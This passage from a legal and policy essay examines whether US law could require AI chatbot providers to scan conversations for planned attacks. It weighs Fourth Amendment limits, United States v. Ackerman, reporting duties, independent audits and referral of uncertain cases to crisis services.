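A US law that ordered providers to search for threats could make it harder to convict the people they found. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a company's own searches, but a company that searches because the law compels it may count as the government's agent. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied the amendment to railroads that tested employees' blood and urine under federal safety rules.

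If Congress required OpenAI to scan every conversation for planned attacks, a defendant whose messages were flagged could argue in court that the scan was a government search without a warrant. A judge might then exclude the messages and whatever police found because of them. Police might still have stopped the attack in time, but prosecutors could lose much of their case.

*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows that this problem can arise even when the provider's own search is private. AOL's software recognized one of four images attached to an email as known child abuse material, and AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC. An analyst there opened the email and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or agent, partly because Congress had given it special duties and powers. It also held that the analyst had searched further than AOL had.

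The decision concerned the clearinghouse and did not make AOL an agent of the state. Courts have generally treated providers' voluntary scanning as a private search, even though federal law requires providers to report the child abuse material they find. Congress could therefore probably require providers to report threats they already know about. If it also created a clearinghouse for those reports, it would be legally safer for the clearinghouse's staff to read only the messages that the provider's reviewers had read.

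That solution leaves a large gap, because a company that isn't required to look for threats can avoid having to report them by not looking. OpenAI would have to report threats that its classifiers and reviewers found, while a rival with no safety team would have no such obligation. EU law has the same weakness. A company could go further and build a chatbot whose conversations it can't read.

Legislators could require safety measures that don't involve searching users' conversations on behalf of the police. Bill C-34, for example, requires the chatbot itself to respond to a user in crisis, which it can do without sending information about the user outside the service. A US court might not accept a similar mandate, because OpenAI's First Amendment argument could apply to a law that dictates what a chatbot must say.

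### Criteria, audits and a crisis service

Publishing the criteria for reporting threats is the mildest alternative to a legal duty to report them. It would let outsiders compare companies and tell users what may be reported. A person planning an attack could also read the criteria and avoid the words that trigger a report, but companies can publish the test their reviewers apply without revealing how the software detects cases. OpenAI has already published much of its test, and attackers careful enough to study it would probably use another service.

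An independent audit is needed to check whether staff follow the published criteria. The EU already requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with the Digital Services Act, including Article 18. Bill C-34 would let the Canadian regulator accredit researchers and order companies to give them data. Either system could reveal that managers overruled their investigators, if the auditors or researchers could read the internal discussion as well as the final decision. A company that pays its own auditor has some influence over how thoroughly the auditor investigates, so a regulator should choose which cases to examine.

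Another proposal is to send uncertain cases to a crisis service instead of the police. A counselor might call the user who spends six weeks writing realistic shooting scenes and ask him about the writing. If he turned out to be a novelist, the call would be awkward, but the police would not be involved. If he sounded dangerous, the counselor could bring in the police with better information than the provider had.

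US law restricts when providers can refer threats to crisis services. Where the Stored Communications Act applies, a provider could use the emergency exception to send messages to a county's crisis team but not to a private charity running a hotline. In an uncertain case, staff may not believe there is an emergency, and then they couldn't use the exception for either. To allow these referrals, Congress would have to write a new exception, with limits on what the crisis service could keep or pass on.

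The service would also need people willing to take these cases. Many US cities now send mental health workers instead of police to some emergency calls, but usually not when the person may be armed. A counselor might reasonably visit a man who writes about shootings and has never mentioned owning a gun, but she would call the police about one who says he has a rifle and will go to the school on Friday.
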